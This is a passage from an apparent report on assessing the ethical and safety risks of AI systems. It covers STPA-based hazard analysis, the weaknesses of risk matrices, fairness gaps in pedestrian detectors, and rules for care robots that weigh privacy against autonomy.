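STPA analysts begin by listing unacceptable losses, which may be ethical as well as physical. The losses De Troya and colleagues list include the denial of benefits to eligible people, a decline in the system's performance, and people's inability to contest a decision.

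The analysts then identify hazards, which Leveson defines as system states that can lead to a loss. One hazard in the Dutch analysis is that people cannot see how Avola reaches its recommendations. A caseworker may then trust a wrong recommendation, and an applicant may not know what to challenge.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Control actions run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. The table shows a simplified version of the Dutch city's control structure, in which only the manager's targets are invented.

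| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermen | The city's use of Avola | Approve or reject the tool | Results of risk assessments |
| Product owner | The software supplier | Request changes | New versions and test results |
| Manager and quality staff | Caseworkers | Set targets and check departures from Avola's advice | Written justifications |
| Caseworker | The applicant's benefit | Grant or refuse it | Records, Avola's advice and complaints |

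The analysts go through the control actions and look for conditions that would make each one unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the caseworker's power to overrule Avola, the first three produce these entries:

- The caseworker overrules a correct approval because the applicant seems untrustworthy.
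- The caseworker does not overrule a refusal that should not stand.
- The caseworker overrules a refusal only after the applicant has lost her home.

The last condition doesn't apply to a single decision, but it would apply if payments stayed suspended after an inquiry had cleared the applicant.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. They examine the controller's goals, its model of the process, and the feedback it gets or lacks. This step can uncover harm that occurs even when every part works.

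Suppose a caseworker has 24 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or 20 minutes each. One applicant's savings are just over the limit because she is putting money aside for a funeral. Her records are current, and Avola correctly reports that she is over the limit. The law allows an exception for hardship, which Avola cannot assess. The caseworker could grant the exception, but writing the justification takes 45 minutes, more than the time allotted for two other files, so the caseworker accepts the refusal and meets the day's target. The quality staff check only departures from Avola's advice, so they never look at the file. The woman gets no help even though the records, the software, the caseworker and the quality check have all met their specifications.

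In STPA, such measures follow from a safety constraint, which is usually the hazard restated as a requirement. Here, the constraint is that caseworkers must have enough time to depart from the tool's advice. The manager could count an exception as three files, and the quality staff could check a random sample of refusals. More training would not meet the constraint, because it would not give caseworkers more time.

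De Troya and colleagues give a similar but less detailed scenario, based on a comment by a legal adviser at a civil society organisation. The adviser suggested that time pressure and the need to justify departures from Avola's advice might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with it. The scenario is plausible but untested, because no caseworkers or benefit applicants took part in the study. The city could test it by comparing how often caseworkers overrule the tool in busy and quiet weeks.

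The analysis also traces the harm further up the organisation. If the woman complains, her complaint goes to her caseworker. If staff handle complaints one at a time and nobody counts them, the product owner may never learn that the same mistake keeps happening or ask the supplier to correct it. The city's fundamental rights assessment contained no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An ombudsman who investigates will find that the assessment also mentions "legal tests" of the software but doesn't describe them.

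### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies to find out whether companies might use FMEA and STPA for ethical risks. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers.

The participants had no common definition of such a risk. Some defined it as harm to users or society, others as a breach of their company's published principles, and a smaller group as a violation of human rights. Most began an assessment by mapping possible harms. To do this, they read about similar products, imagined the best and worst outcomes and, when they had the money, consulted affected communities. Engineers tested models, for example by comparing results for different groups, while some managers examined how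 product teams worked. Participants from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews. Once a product was on sale, participants had no rigorous way to find new risks and depended on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors.

The practitioners liked that both methods would bring order to this work, and FMEA resembled exercises that some already did. But they found it hard to divide a large model into separate functions, and they thought FMEA gave too little guidance on how people interact with a system. Likelihood was also hard to score. One researcher said that you often cannot tell whether a future risk is 10% or 90% likely.

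STPA appealed to them because it starts with people and what those people could lose. It also helped them think about several causes acting together. But some doubted that feedback loops could represent social relationships accurately, and others did not know where the diagram should stop, for instance when the harm is ecological. They expected STPA to require more training and more cooperation between teams. They were unsure how to use either method to analyse a general-purpose model whose uses nobody had yet defined.

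They expected their own organisations to be the main obstacle. Product teams get credit for launches and researchers for papers, and an ethics assessment can delay both. Some reviews were voluntary, responsibility for shared components was unclear, and certain problems would take years to fix. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change how they reward engineers.

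The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre to explain FMEA and a new surgical technique to explain STPA. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and most worked for large multinational companies. Their answers are therefore much better evidence about the obstacles, which they dealt with every day, than about how well either method works.

### From silos to systems

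In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They covered the preparation of training data, the integration of the model into a product, and its use by artists. They found social and ethical risks at these stages without altering either method, and with little information about the model itself.

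In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They based it on their experience of applying STPA to three systems. The first, an alarm for late-onset sepsis (a dangerous infection in premature babies), was running in a Dutch hospital without doctors acting on its output. The second was an artificial pancreas with an algorithm, still at the research stage, that learns how much insulin to give. The third was a text-to-image tool for film storyboards.

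PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA, but analysts look for social losses, such as loss of privacy or diversity, as well as injuries and poor performance. It also allows for changes in who or what has control. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, it only gives them feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls the doctors, and the analyst has to draw a different diagram. Another adaptation covers models that change after an update or retraining, because safeguards designed for the old version may no longer be adequate.

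The table gives one finding for each system. The last column explains how a test of the components could miss it.

| System | Some of the losses considered | Unsafe control action | Why component tests could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | A baby's life, patient privacy | The system gives so many alarms that doctors stop responding | The model may meet its accuracy target |
| Insulin dosing | The patient's life, comfort and autonomy | A doctor prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient | The algorithm may dose simulated patients correctly |
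| Storyboard tool | Creativity, diversity, accessibility | The responsible AI team sends its filter requirements too late | The filter may work well for the product it was designed for |

The storyboard analysis identified 47 unsafe control actions: 22 in data preparation, 16 in integration and nine in use. Many came from poor coordination. For example, an overworked responsible AI team might miss a deadline, and the product team might launch with old filters that let harmful images through or block the vocabulary of a marginalised community. Testing the image model alone would not reveal the missed deadline or its effect.

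Rismani, Dobbe and Moon make a similar argument about the sepsis alarm. An audit could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, yet a doctor might still misread an alarm and misdiagnose a baby. The argument is convincing, but they did not have a second team audit the components and compare the results. The lead author carried out the analyses, although the co-authors reviewed them and outside experts helped check the hazards.

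The insulin case shows that analysts can list an ethical loss and still miss its causes. When the team analysed the working device, they found 17 unsafe control actions, none of which directly concerned a social or ethical risk, although autonomy was on the list of losses. Yet in the diagram, the patient had no direct way to give feedback to the pump or the algorithm, which someone who wants to adjust a dose before exercising might well see as a loss of autonomy. The team did find an ethical problem when they analysed the algorithm's design, because a narrow training environment could leave out under-represented groups and lead the algorithm to give them the wrong doses.

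### Hiring filters, fairness and frontier AI

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) changed STPA's scope and replaced its term "unsafe control actions" with "unethical AI actions". Zhou and Chen applied it to a system that shortlists job applicants. In their worked example on transparency, the loss is that nobody can explain a decision in a way all users understand. The unethical action is giving a wrong explanation, and its possible causes include an unsuitable method, wrong settings and poor data. The analysts turn these causes into requirements, such as showing users how faithful an explanation is to the model.

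These entries give developers something they can check. But several of the losses are just missing documents, and the matching hazards are almost identical to them. For instance, the loss of documentation about training data follows from the hazard that nobody has obtained the documentation. An applicant rejected by an unfair filter loses an interview she should have had, even if the company documented the filter perfectly. An analyst who started with that lost interview would have to look for unfair decisions as well as missing records.

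*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) focuses more on how people are affected. Experts in the process and experts in bias look for fairness problems throughout an organisation's work, record where each one occurs and rate its impact and likelihood. They also record the issues they judge to carry no risk, so that others can question those judgements.

Neither approach is specific to generative AI or to agents that act on their own, and none of the three systems behind PHASE was such an agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most advanced models, but it studies how people could lose control of them, not unfair treatment or loss of privacy.

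### Who chooses the losses, and what the diagram leaves out

An STPA can only explain losses that analysts have listed. The PHASE guideline recommends listing four to six losses and no more than ten, so analysts have to leave some out. Its worked example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The list begins with the reputation of the company that makes COMPAS, followed by justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. It does not name the loss of a defendant's freedom, although "loss of justice" may include it.

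*From Silos to Systems* replies that a written list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. That is true for people who see the list and have enough influence to change it. The city should therefore invite benefit applicants and caseworkers to help write the list before anyone draws the diagram. Even a good list will not determine whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues observe that FMEA or STPA could make gender-classification software slightly safer without addressing the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

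Control diagrams also describe organisations better than they describe cultures or histories. In the Dutch study, the municipal ombudsman's staff added the least to the maps. One said that their work concerned "the human interest", which was a completely different way of thinking. Another pointed out that the maps showed only one human connection, the meeting between citizen and caseworker.

This can lead analysts to misread the feedback. Suppose many families in the city avoid complaining because they remember the childcare benefits scandal and fear that the authorities will investigate them. The complaints channel in the diagram works, but the diagram doesn't show that people are afraid to use it. An analyst who doesn't know this history could take the small number of complaints as evidence that the decisions are fair.

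The work also takes time. The lead analyst of the text-to-image study spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage, so STPA alone took 30 to 36 hours for the three stages. That does not include the workshops with 15 artists or the interviews with eight developers and evaluators. The PHASE guideline suggests that analysts can easily find two to five causal scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the storyboard tool's 47 unsafe control actions would produce 94 to 235 scenarios to write, check and turn into requirements.

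*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to process the many entries that an STPA generates and to help analysts trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. The entries still depend on knowing how the organisation works. De Troya and colleagues learned that from interviews, workshops and a rights assessment that the city had not published in its register.

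## Rating severity and likelihood

An STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, and a HAZOP can easily fill several pages. Assessors can't address them all at once, so they rate each risk and start with the highest. They usually use a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. Critics have found serious faults in the matrix even for physical risks, and those faults get worse when assessors use it to compare a physical harm, such as a broken hip, with an ethical one, such as the loss of privacy from a bedroom camera.

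### The matrix applied to the care robot

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a typical matrix for general-purpose AI, with five levels each for likelihood and severity. Likelihood 1 might mean a chance below 1%, and likelihood 5 a chance above 90%. Severity 1 might mean a mild inconvenience, and severity 5 a death or more than $10 million in financial damage. The assessor multiplies the two levels and concentrates on the risks with the highest products.

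If the care robot drops someone once in 100,000 lifts, the woman has about a 3% chance of being dropped each year, which we can rate as likelihood 2. A broken hip is severity 4. The bedroom camera films her every day, so its likelihood is 5, but its severity depends on who rates it. A neighbour who finds such a camera reassuring rates it 2, while the woman, who hates undressing in front of it, rates it 4.

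| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall during a lift | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Constant bedroom video, rated by the neighbour | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Constant bedroom video, rated by the woman | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose the manufacturer treats a hazard as urgent when its severity multiplied by its likelihood is 15 or more. The camera would then need a redesign under the woman's rating but not under the neighbour's. No test of the camera could establish which of them is right, so the result depends on a value judgement. Oddly, the table also ranks the fall last whoever rates the video, although most people would worry more about a broken hip than about a camera that their neighbour likes.

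The fall's score also depends on what the assessor counts. The 3% chance applies to a single home. Across a thousand homes, at least one fall is practically certain, so the product rises from 8 to 20. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends risk matrices to AI developers but warns that the level of detail matters too. Describing a risk more finely produces more entries, each with a lower score. If assessors split the fall equally into slips, muscle spasms and power cuts, each has a chance just under 1% and drops to likelihood 1. The highest product for a fall is then 4, even though the robot is no safer.

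### Multiplying ranks

The numbers on these scales are ranks. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ranks form an ordinal scale, which supports only comparisons of order. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or distance, on which 4 is twice 2. Multiplying ranks is an easy mistake to miss when numbers replace words such as "high" and "moderate". FMEA's priority numbers have the same fault, since they multiply three ranks.

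The order of these two risks depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the ranks. Krisper lists several common ways to number five ranks, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the ranks in the same order. If the manufacturer uses the doubling numbers for severity, the fall's severity becomes 8 and its product 16, while the neighbour's rating of the video stays at 10, so the fall ranks first. If the manufacturer also uses the doubling numbers for likelihood, the video's likelihood becomes 16 and its product 32, so the video ranks first again.

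A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order when simple arithmetic shows which is larger. In an example that Krisper takes from earlier critics, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably fall in the highest frequency class. The first leak would get a medium rating because its severity would count as negligible, while the second would get a high rating. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

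In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. Cox also found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, matrices can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than picking at random. A joint assessment of physical and ethical hazards tends to produce this pattern. Falls and battery fires are rare and severe, while filming, nagging reminders and misheard requests happen daily and do little damage each time.

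Unclear boundaries between ranks also let assessors choose the rank that suits them. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, combines ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to set how strict the development process must be. One exposure rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. Krisper points out that nobody has defined the border between them, even though moving a borderline case from the strictest class to the one below can halve the development effort. A manufacturer that wants to keep its bedroom camera has a similar incentive to listen to the neighbour.

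Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of real quantities, using ranges to express uncertainty. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise probabilities for advanced AI, which has little history of failures to learn from. This would work for the fall, since the manufacturer could estimate that each home has a 1% to 10% chance of one per year. It works less well for the camera. An assessor can count the hours of filming and the people with access, but there is no unit for measuring how much more humiliated one woman is than another.

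It is safer to keep severity and likelihood as separate ratings than to combine them. Both are needed, as the assessment of the toy bear RoboTed illustrates. Winfield and Winkle present their high, medium and low levels as ratings of likelihood. Tripping over the bear and an overheating battery are both rated medium, though only the battery could start a house fire.

### Severity before likelihood

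Assessors with two separate ratings still need to decide which risk to deal with first. They can use the criteria in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies judge the severity of an effect on people by its scale, its scope and how far it can be put right. The table applies these criteria to three harms from the care robot.

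| | Broken hip | Live bedroom video | Leaked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: how grave is it for each person? | Pain, surgery and perhaps a lasting loss of mobility | Anything from mild unease to humiliation | Humiliation, and possible use against her |
| Scope: how many people does it affect? | Up to 29 a year in a thousand homes | Every user, visitor and nurse in those rooms | Everyone in the stolen files |
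| Can anyone put it right? | Often only partly | The filming can stop, but the lost privacy does not come back | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

If a company cannot address every effect at once, the Principles call on it to start with the most severe ones, or those that could not be repaired if it delayed. Likelihood matters less, so a company should not leave a grave harm until last just because it is improbable.

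Ranking by severity first changes the care robot's list. With the neighbour's rating, the fall has severity 4 and the camera has severity 2, so the manufacturer starts with the fall. With the woman's rating, both have severity 4, and the camera goes first because it is more likely. The order still depends on whose rating is used, but anyone reading the list can see that the disagreement is about the camera's severity.

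Applied rigidly, this ordering would be unreasonable because it would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of death above the daily humiliation of a thousand women. The UN Principles avoid this problem because they set the order in which a company addresses harms it has to address anyway, not which risks are tolerable. Scope also depends partly on likelihood, since the number of women who break a hip depends on how often the robot drops them. An assessor who includes the 29 falls in both ratings therefore counts them twice.

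The Council of Europe has developed a human rights assessment specifically for AI, called HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment). The UK's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal, and the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024. It is non-binding guidance. According to the OECD, it combines a general methodology with an operational model, takes account of technical, legal, social and economic factors, and covers both the severity and the probability of risks.

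HUDERIA also includes a process for consulting the people affected, and severity ratings need one. If the neighbour gives a 2 and the woman gives a 4, assessors would do better to record both ratings than to write down 3, which neither of them gave. For a thousand users, they might record that 600 rated the camera 2 and 400 rated it 4, with their reasons. A design that suits the 600 may be unacceptable to the 400, and the average of 2.8 would hide this.

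### When the intrusion is certain

The camera films the woman because its designers intended it to, but a likelihood rating of 5 treats the filming as a frequent accident. The UN Principles distinguish potential effects on people, which a company should prevent or mitigate, from actual effects, which have already occurred and which it should remedy. Before the robot goes on sale, the manufacturer can ask how likely a user is to fall, but it already knows that the camera will film every user. The intrusion is an actual effect from the first evening of use.

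When an intrusion is certain to happen, rating its likelihood doesn't help the assessor. The test in human rights law is whether the intrusion is justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate purpose, that no less intrusive method would serve that purpose, and that the benefit is worth the loss. For the camera, the assessor would want to know how many falls it detects that a pressure mat beside the bed would miss.

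Likelihood becomes useful again for the events that may follow from the filming. The assessor can separate them like this:

| Event | Likelihood | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The camera films her undressing | Certain by design | Read the specification |
| A remote supervisor watches her undress | Depends on working practice | Check the access logs and watch a shift |
| Somebody steals the recordings | Low if security is good | Have specialists attack the system |
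| She starts dressing in the bathroom | Differs between users | Ask the users |

This table also prevents the common mistake of giving "privacy" a single likelihood rating. If a security team reports that a leak is very unlikely, somebody may rate privacy as a whole at 1, which is correct only for the theft row.

### What an average hides

A good estimate of likelihood can still mislead if it combines people who face different risks. For example, the pedestrian detector in a delivery robot or self-driving car might miss 1% of adults and 3% of children, with children making up 10% of the people it encounters.

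| | Encounters | Miss rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Children | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.2% | 120 |

The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%. If the safety requirement is a miss rate of no more than 1.5%, the detector passes, even though it is three times as likely to miss a child as an adult. The miss rate for children could double to 6% and the detector would still pass.

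The average miss rate also depends on where the vehicle goes. Outside a school, half of the pedestrians might be children, and the same detector would miss 2% of all pedestrians there. It would then fail a requirement that it meets across the city as a whole. The remedy is to set a limit for each group as well as for the total.

Testers need enough people in the smaller group. In a test with only 100 children, a detector with a true miss rate of 3% has about a one-in-five chance of missing at most one child. It would then look as good with children as with adults.

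### Tests of pedestrian detectors

Researchers have found gaps of this kind in real detectors. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that leading algorithms performed clearly worse on children. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors for differences by age, gender and skin tone, using 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people added 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels, and one dataset already had 3,513 skin-tone labels. The study counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlapped the correct one by more than half.

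In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed children more often than adults by an average of 19.67 percentage points, and people with dark skin more often than people with light skin by 7.52 points. Li and colleagues later revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised version, the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points, but the skin-tone gap fell to 0.44 points.

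The first version's skin-tone result already called for caution, because the average gap of 7.52 points described none of the eight detectors well. YOLOX and RetinaNet had gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged only about a quarter of a point. The gap between women and men was close to zero by day and 3.5 points at night in the first version, and the revised version also found that detectors missed more women at night.

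Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians with age labels. With the revised figures, the overall miss rate is about 24.3%, barely half a percentage point above the rate for adults. Someone who read only the overall rate would not know that the detectors missed nearly half of the children.

These figures come from single images, while a car takes many images a second and may have other sensors, so they are not the chance that a car will hit someone. Li and colleagues attribute the age gap mainly to size, because children appear smaller in an image and detectors struggle with small objects. The gap is just as dangerous whatever its cause. It is a fairness hazard that can lead to physical injury, so an ethics team and a safety team would both have reason to list it.

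Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, used a much larger sample: 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They did not test age, gender or skin tone. They compared poses, again with eight detectors, and at one common setting they found these average differences in miss rate:

- People with their legs together were 6.8 points worse off than people in mid-stride.
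- People seen from the side were 3.0 points worse off than people facing the car and 6.3 points worse off than people facing away.
- Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

With so many pedestrians, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also calculated the size of each effect. The average differences between poses were small, while hidden legs had a much larger effect. Pose is not a social group, since everyone turns sideways at times. But a person seen from the side is often crossing the road, so the detectors do worse in a pose where a miss is particularly dangerous.

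Reducing one gap can widen another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave a general-purpose detector extra training on pedestrian images, at the strictest setting its gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but its gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps, so accuracy and fairness do not always conflict.

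A car can also detect a pedestrian and still fail to stop. Some researchers use language models to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether those decisions depend on who is crossing. They described 3,157 real street scenes in text, each with a pedestrian about to cross, and changed only the description of that person. The models then decided whether the car should stop.

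Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text did not specify gender, but for 61% when it described them as female. It stopped for 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped 95% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of the time for every other disability label. GPT-4o stopped almost always, with differences of around half a percentage point. Yoldas and colleagues cite US research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white ones for human drivers to yield, so models that learn from human behaviour could learn to do the same.

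None of these models was driving a car, and three of the four were small. A camera would not show that somebody is paralysed, so the text test exaggerates how much information a car would have about pedestrians. But the test does show that a manufacturer could fix every gap in its detector and still have a car that treats pedestrians unequally.

### What existing ethics measures capture

Pedestrian detection is an unusually easy case because failing to detect a person can lead directly to an injury. *Measuring What Matters* examined whether ethics measures in general can be linked to harm in this way. It collected 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them by ethical principle, by the part of the system they measure, and by the hazards and harms they could indicate. Fairness accounted for 367 measures, transparency for 167, privacy for 112 and trust for 84. Seven other principles, including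 autonomy and dignity, together accounted for 79. Some measures counted towards more than one principle.

Most of the measures apply to the model (453) or its output (337). Only 201 cover the interaction between the user and the output, where a user might notice that the robot had misunderstood her. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. A fairness score for a speech model therefore indicates a hazard, but somebody still has to find out whether that hazard leaves stroke survivors thirsty.

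Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and even then, few of the papers discussed where the threshold should be. A safety engineer can compare a brake's holding force of 900 newtons with the load, but an assessor has nothing to compare with a finding that an explanation is "sparse". None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, although many ethical harms build up over months.

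The review covers papers up to early 2024 and leaves out AI with a physical body, so better measures for robots may exist. The researchers also had to interpret many papers to decide which hazard each measure indicated, and another team might have sorted some measures differently.

### Fairness, privacy and autonomy compared

Fairness is the easiest to measure of the three ethical concerns about the home care robot, because the manufacturer can compare error rates between groups using recorded speech. Most of the measures with a stated criterion in *Measuring What Matters* concern fairness. But the manufacturer has to know which speakers have had a stroke, which is private health information. It must therefore either create a privacy hazard to measure fairness or pay volunteers to make the recordings.

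Mathematical measures of privacy are precise but address a narrower problem. The k-value is the size of the smallest group of people whose records look identical. If the company removes names from its data but keeps each user's age and district, and the woman is the only 82-year-old in her district, the k-value is 1 and anyone who knows her can pick out her record. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Its parameter ε sets the maximum privacy loss, and δ is the probability that this guarantee fails.

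Such figures describe how well data are protected. Of the 112 privacy measures in the review, 71 concern the data or other input. They would not detect the technician who watches the woman undress through a live feed and records nothing. To detect that, the manufacturer needs to record who opened the camera, when and why, and treat a single unjustified viewing as a failure. Statistics cannot determine whether the camera should be in the bedroom at all.

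Autonomy is the hardest to assess. Researchers can record how often people accept a system's suggestions, how far its advice shifts their decisions, or how much control they feel they have. If the woman follows 95% of the robot's suggestions, it may be because most of them are sensible or because she has stopped thinking about them. Asking her how much control she feels helps only up to a point, because someone who has slowly given up her own routine may feel content. People's reports made up 137 of the 791 measures, and the reviewers had difficulty determining which hazards and harms those measures indicated.

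A direct test of ability would be more informative. The manufacturer could ask a sample of users to sort a week's pills without help before the robot arrives, and again every three months. It would also need to test similar people who have no robot, since some would lose the skill anyway as they aged. If 30% of the robot's users could no longer sort their pills after a year, compared with 12% of the others, the difference of 18 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the robot's effect, provided the two groups were alike at the start.

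## Choosing protective measures when safety and ethics conflict

After rating the risks, assessors must decide how to reduce them. For physical hazards, ISO/IEC puts design first, then guards, then information, and this order also suits many ethical hazards. But a measure that protects people physically can intrude on their privacy or override their wishes, and assessors can't use this order to decide whether safety matters more than privacy or choice.

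### The preferred order applied to a camera

The table compares measures against a fall during a lift with measures against the loss of privacy from the bedroom camera.

| Rank | Fall during a lift | Bedroom camera |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A bed that lowers to the height of the chair | No camera, and a pressure mat beside the bed instead |
| Guards and protective devices | Brakes that lock the arms when the power fails | Encryption, and a video feed that opens only after a fall alarm |
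| Information for users | A card asking her to keep her arms folded | A recording light, a notice and a consent form |

The reasons for the ranking mostly carry over. Not making a recording removes the risk that someone will steal it, whereas passwords leak and people sign forms without reading them. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, apply similar reasoning to a robot that helps people dress. They note that a motion sensor using infrared or ultrasound may raise fewer privacy concerns than one using a camera. Their robot can also call support staff by voice alone, since the user may be undressed.

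Winfield and Winkle's proposals for the toy bear RoboTed also fit all three levels. They suggested removing its child minder mode, encrypting its connection, and signalling to the child when her parents are listening.

The comparison between access limits and guards is weaker. A guard on a saw keeps everyone's fingers away from the blade, while an access limit lets some people through. The technician who watched the woman undress may have had a valid password. A feed that stays closed until the robot detects a fall is closer to a guard, because it keeps out authorised staff as well as hackers.

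The comparison is least convincing for consent, because consent can make an intrusion legitimate, whereas a warning label doesn't make a blade any less sharp. If the woman wants the camera because she is afraid of lying on the floor all night, filming her may not wrong her at all. If she refuses, the manufacturer cannot make up for that with better encryption. Consent is therefore a condition that the filming has to meet, and it doesn't belong at the bottom of the list with the recording light.

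Her consent doesn't replace the higher-ranked measures either. A manufacturer should not ask her to accept a live feed if an automatic alarm would protect her just as well. Her consent means little if her only alternative is to leave her home, and she cannot consent for the visiting nurse.

Specialists disagree about what a consent requirement achieves. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues interviewed four academic experts about rules for a rehabilitation robot (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). One rule prevented the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, but another thought it only stated a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the latter view. The distinction is useful because a consent form can satisfy the law without giving the patient much choice.

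### When one measure creates another risk

A camera that detects falls lowers the risk of injury but raises the risk to privacy. Before weighing these risks, assessors should check whether another design avoids most of the conflict. The figures below are invented and are based on 100 night-time falls a year across all the homes that use the robot.

| Measure | Falls detected | What other people can see |
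|---|---|---|
| Camera with a live feed to remote staff | 95 | Her bedroom, day and night |
| Camera that analyses images inside the robot and sends only an alarm | 93 | Nothing, unless somebody breaks into the robot |
| Smart watch that detects falls | 80 | Nothing, since there are no images |

The live feed detects two more falls than the alarm-only camera, but exposes every user's bedroom all year. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that safety should not come at the unjustified expense of values such as fairness and autonomy. The live feed would be hard to justify on that basis. Choosing between the alarm-only camera and the watch is more difficult, because the watch misses 13 more falls. Some women would accept that to avoid a camera in the bedroom. Since the woman herself bears most of the risk, the manufacturer could offer both devices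 and let her choose.

EU lawmakers had to balance safety against privacy in driver monitoring. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new car models to warn distracted drivers, and manufacturers commonly use a camera pointed at the driver's face. The regulation lets the system keep only the data it needs for this purpose, denies third parties access and requires deletion immediately after processing. The camera still monitors the driver, but insurers cannot obtain the images. Investigators also cannot use them to find out where the driver was looking before a crash.

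A robot that refuses an unsafe request creates a different conflict. Suppose the woman has slipped in the bathroom and asks the robot to lift her, although the manufacturer has tested it only in the bedroom. Refusing protects her from a second fall, but it overrides her decision and leaves her on a cold floor. The refusal is easier to defend if the robot explains it and offers to call a carer. It is also less serious than physically stopping her from doing something herself, for example by locking the front door, because she remains free to act without the robot.

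Removing demographic data can resemble inherently safe design, because a company can't leak medical histories it doesn't hold, but removing the data also hides unfairness. The speech model's error rate is 15% for stroke survivors and 3% for everyone else. If stroke survivors make up 5% of users, the overall error rate is 3.6%, and without health labels the company sees only that average.

Testing the model on paid volunteers would limit the privacy risk to people who had agreed to it. But the company would have to repeat the test after each update. It might also still underestimate the problem, because people with the most severe speech difficulties may be the least likely to volunteer.

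### A rule about curtains

Engineers have to turn such choices into instructions a robot can follow. Townsend and colleagues do this with SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Their dressing robot has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen. It receives data from the user's smart watch, controls the curtains, and can contact a support team.

The process starts with broad principles, such as autonomy and privacy. Because a robot cannot act on "autonomy", Townsend and colleagues choose something concrete to stand in for it, such as obeying an instruction or obtaining consent. They match this to one of the robot's capabilities, such as voice recognition, and write a simple rule. Stakeholders then look for situations where the rule would violate another principle, and add an exception for each. Every exception can cause new problems, so they recheck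 the rule after each change.

One finished rule, slightly shortened, reads:

When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The opening line respects her autonomy, and the exception for undressing protects her privacy. Refusing her request might upset her badly, though, so the last line puts her psychological health first. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the robot also warns her before opening the curtains in that case.

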